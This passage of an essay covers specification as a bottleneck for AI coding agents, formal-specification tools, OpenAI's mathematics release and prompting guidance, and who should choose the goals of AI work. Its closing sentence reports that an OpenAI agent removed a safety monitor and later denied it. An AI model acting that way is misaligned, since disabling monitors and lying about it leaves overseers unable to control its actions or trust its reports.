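Some of that gain may also come from more reliable editing rather than better requirements. Many of Claude Code's changes failed because they didn't fit into the existing code, which rarely happened with WiseSpec. Among the changes that did fit, Claude Code's were right more often than WiseSpec's in four of the six rows, though this comparison is somewhat unfair to WiseSpec, since the tasks on which only Claude Code failed to produce a usable change were probably harder.

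With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, WiseSpec solved 56% of the Pro tasks and Claude Code solved 53%. That difference could easily be chance. If the two were equally good and had different results on only three tasks, the same one would solve all three a quarter of the time.

WiseSpec also has trouble detecting a mistake it makes consistently, because the code and tests both come from the same requirements. A wrong rule about Mill Court would pass the tests, as can happen when an agent writes tests for its own code. The method is better at catching vague requirements, because the code and the tests may reflect different readings of them.

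### Is specification now the bottleneck in software?

Tian calls the quality of requirements a "fundamental bottleneck" in generating code for existing projects. The best argument for this view is that models keep getting better at coding, but this improvement doesn't give them facts that only the client knows.

For jobs like those in the Upwork experiment, missing requirements were a much larger obstacle than everything else combined. Complete requirements raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate from 6% to 75%, so missing requirements accounted for 69 percentage points of failure and everything else for 25.

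Specification isn't always the bottleneck. In the near misses that Khatri inspected, the agents mostly knew what to do but made mistakes doing it. Better models also reduce both kinds of failure, because they ask better questions. After questioning the client, GPT-6 Astra passed more of the Upwork jobs than Luna did. The bottleneck argument is strongest for new work that one person asks another to do, and weakest for a well-described bug in a difficult program.

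### Checks that describe what the code already does

Models can now write formal specifications for existing programs, which used to take experts a long time. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for C programs. One agent plans which functions and loops need specifications, and another writes them. A verifier then tries to prove that the specifications match the code. If the proof fails, a third agent repairs them. A fourth looks for specifications that are true but too weak to be useful.

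On 50 real programs, 96.8% of SpecAgent's statements were correct, and they covered 89.0% of the reference specifications. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as accurate (96.1%) but covered less (82.4%). On average, SpecAgent took 28 minutes and cost 62 cents per program.

But the agents may edit only the descriptions and never the code. When the two disagree, the description has to change. Let C be all the combinations of input and output that the code produces, S all those that the specification allows, and W all those that people want. SpecAgent requires that C fit inside S, and then tries to shrink S until

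S = C

W doesn't appear in this process. If the code has a bug, a perfect specification of this kind includes the bug, and the verifier will prove that the program behaves as specified.

One of SpecAgent's checks tests whether a specification is precise, but not whether it is correct. The system calls a function twice with the same input and asks the verifier to prove, from the specification alone, that both results are equal. If the address function were in C, "returns a list of addresses" would fail, because many lists fit that description. "Returns every address with at least one closed pipe, in table order" would pass, because only one list fits. That specification would still be incorrect, because the tenants of Mill Court would get a needless notice.

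SpecAgent is useful when others set the goal. Ma and colleagues also tested whether its specifications help to prove 811 target properties that others had chosen. Two thirds of these concerned the absence of errors that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as reading outside an array. SpecAgent's specifications were enough to prove 604 of the targets, compared with 523 for Codex. For the program X509-parser, they were enough to prove all 140 targets, whereas an earlier effort to specify and verify that program by hand took five months.

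A record of what the code does can also help when the company replaces a program. It would have included the sort order that the people delivering notices had come to rely on. If somebody translates the formal version into English, an employee who can't read code might notice that "at least one closed pipe" is wrong.

### Four thousand problems that people had already stated

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and organised the results into 372 groups, each containing a solution to a problem or progress on it. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), most of the problems took a single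 prompt.

One prompt can be enough for an open problem in mathematics because the problem is already mostly specified. Its terms have definitions, and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. This makes it close to Simon's idea of a well structured problem, and very different from a request to "write a notice".

People had also decided that the questions were worth asking, a judgment that doesn't need to be in the prompt. It's easy to write a precise question that a computer could settle in minutes but hardly anyone cares about, such as whether more than half of the primes below a billion contain the digit 7. When a problem has stayed open for decades, that alone suggests that experts have tried to solve it and think the answer would matter.

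People chose the problems, supplied the definitions and set the standard of success. They sometimes made mistakes, as when Erdős misstated a problem. The release shows how much a model can do once that work is finished, but not whether a model would choose good problems. To test that, mathematicians could rate questions from models and from other mathematicians without knowing which came from models.

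People can choose problems less carefully when each attempt takes little effort. A mathematician who has to spend two years on a problem loses a lot by picking the wrong one. If trying a problem takes one prompt, it makes sense to try thousands and see what works. The scarce resource is then the time of the people who read the results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

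### Is choosing the problem the lasting human skill?

In 2023, the World Economic Forum called prompt engineering the top "job of the future". The marketing professor Oguz Acar disagreed in *AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future*, because he expected models to get better at understanding ordinary language. He proposed formulating the problem as "a more enduring and adaptable skill" (quoted in the blog Living on the Real World). *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Acar, 2024) applies the idea to marketing, where managers have to decide which tasks AI should do alone and which it should help people with.

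The prediction about wording has held up well. Optimisers can do much of the work of wording prompts, and newer models need less of that work. The prediction about formulating problems is harder to assess. Acar makes a good point that even a perfect answer is useless if the person asked about the wrong thing. For example, someone who asks for a better notice may never find out that a phone call would have worked.

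But formulating a problem includes noticing it, and models can do some of that if they have the data. An agent with access to the company's call records might find, without an employee having thought of it, that most complaints come from flats above shops, whose tenants never received a notice. The records wouldn't be enough to decide whether to fix the address table before a leaking main. I expect models to take over noticing problems sooner than deciding which to fix first, but none of these experiments compares problems chosen by models with problems chosen by people.

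### Will models infer the rest?

Another view is that people will need to spell out less, because models will work out what they want from context and past conversations. Colleagues who have worked together for years can say "do the usual notice" and get the right one. A model that has read the company's last thirty notices might also produce the right one from that request.

OpenAI's advice to users has moved in this direction. Its documentation for GPT-5.5 describes the model as taking prompts literally, so specific instructions work well, and advises users to define success criteria and stopping rules. For GPT-5.6, TechNews' *OpenAI 為一般使用者發布 GPT-5.6 提示詞指南* (2026) reports simpler advice to ordinary users, which is to start small, say what they want and add rules only when necessary. A prompt can cover the goal, context, style and boundaries.

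By October, OpenAI was warning against too much detail. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) quotes Eric Provencher of OpenAI as saying that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped". OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their context files and task prompts to avoid bloat. This is a company's advice about its own products, but it is consistent with the experiments in which needless constraints made models' work worse.

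Some instructions also stop working as intended when a model's default behavior changes. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the new model writes more concisely by default, so OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts that say "be concise". That instruction is relative to the model's default length, so its effect can change with every upgrade, while a limit such as "at most 120 words" keeps the same meaning.

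In *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026), OpenAI still asks users to give the model a clear assignment and define the output. The advice to trim instructions applies mostly to style and method, and users remain responsible for the goal and the criteria. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that GPT-6 Astra fills "routine gaps" from context and asks the user a question when the answer could change the outcome.

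Inference has two limits that a better model won't entirely remove. First, the company's history covers only past closures. If this is the first closure to affect a hospital, thirty notices to residents won't contain what the engineers need, and may even mislead the model. Second, other people can't check an inference that stays inside the model, so a colleague who wants to know whether the notice is good enough still needs the criteria in writing.

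The model could write the specification from what it has inferred and ask the employee to confirm it. That saves effort only if the employee reads the specification properly, which many users of specification tools don't.

### Who chooses the ends?

The last position is that people should keep choosing the goals, however capable models become. One argument for this is that the people affected know things the model doesn't, but that argument gets weaker as models learn more. A stronger argument is that the authority to choose belongs to the residents, and even if a model could predict exactly what they would choose, they wouldn't have chosen it.

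OpenAI takes this side in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally, because it is of little help in situations nobody anticipated, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model should instead point out what the person may have overlooked, for instance that they might regret sending an angry email, and leave the decision to them.

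By that standard, a model that can meet the reading-grade limit only by deleting the helpline number should tell the employee so, rather than silently delete the number or ignore the limit.

The boundary between goals and means is often hard to see, because value judgements can hide in technical choices. Suppose the address table is unreliable, and the model estimates a probability p that a particular flat will lose its water. If a missed home does harm a and a needless notice does harm b, the company should send the notice when

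p × a > (1 − p) × b

which is the same as p > b / (a + b). If missing a home is 4 times as bad as sending a needless notice, the company should send one whenever p is above 20%. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%. A model can estimate p and do the arithmetic, but the ratio is a judgement about how much the company owes people who might be caught without water. If nobody states it, the code will contain a threshold anyway, and the model will have chosen it.

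A model could estimate the ratio from the company's past decisions. That estimate would reflect how the company has treated residents so far, and the residents may think that treatment was wrong.

The company can't make every such choice itself, and people who have to approve everything soon approve by habit. It can reasonably leave the typeface to the model but ask to see any threshold that decides who gets a warning. Leaving a choice to the model is also a legitimate use of the authority this position protects, as long as the person knows there is a choice.

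The Model Spec gives limited help with hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of its new examples are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show what the model should do when considerations conflict. Models also don't always behave as the document says they should. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and later denied it.
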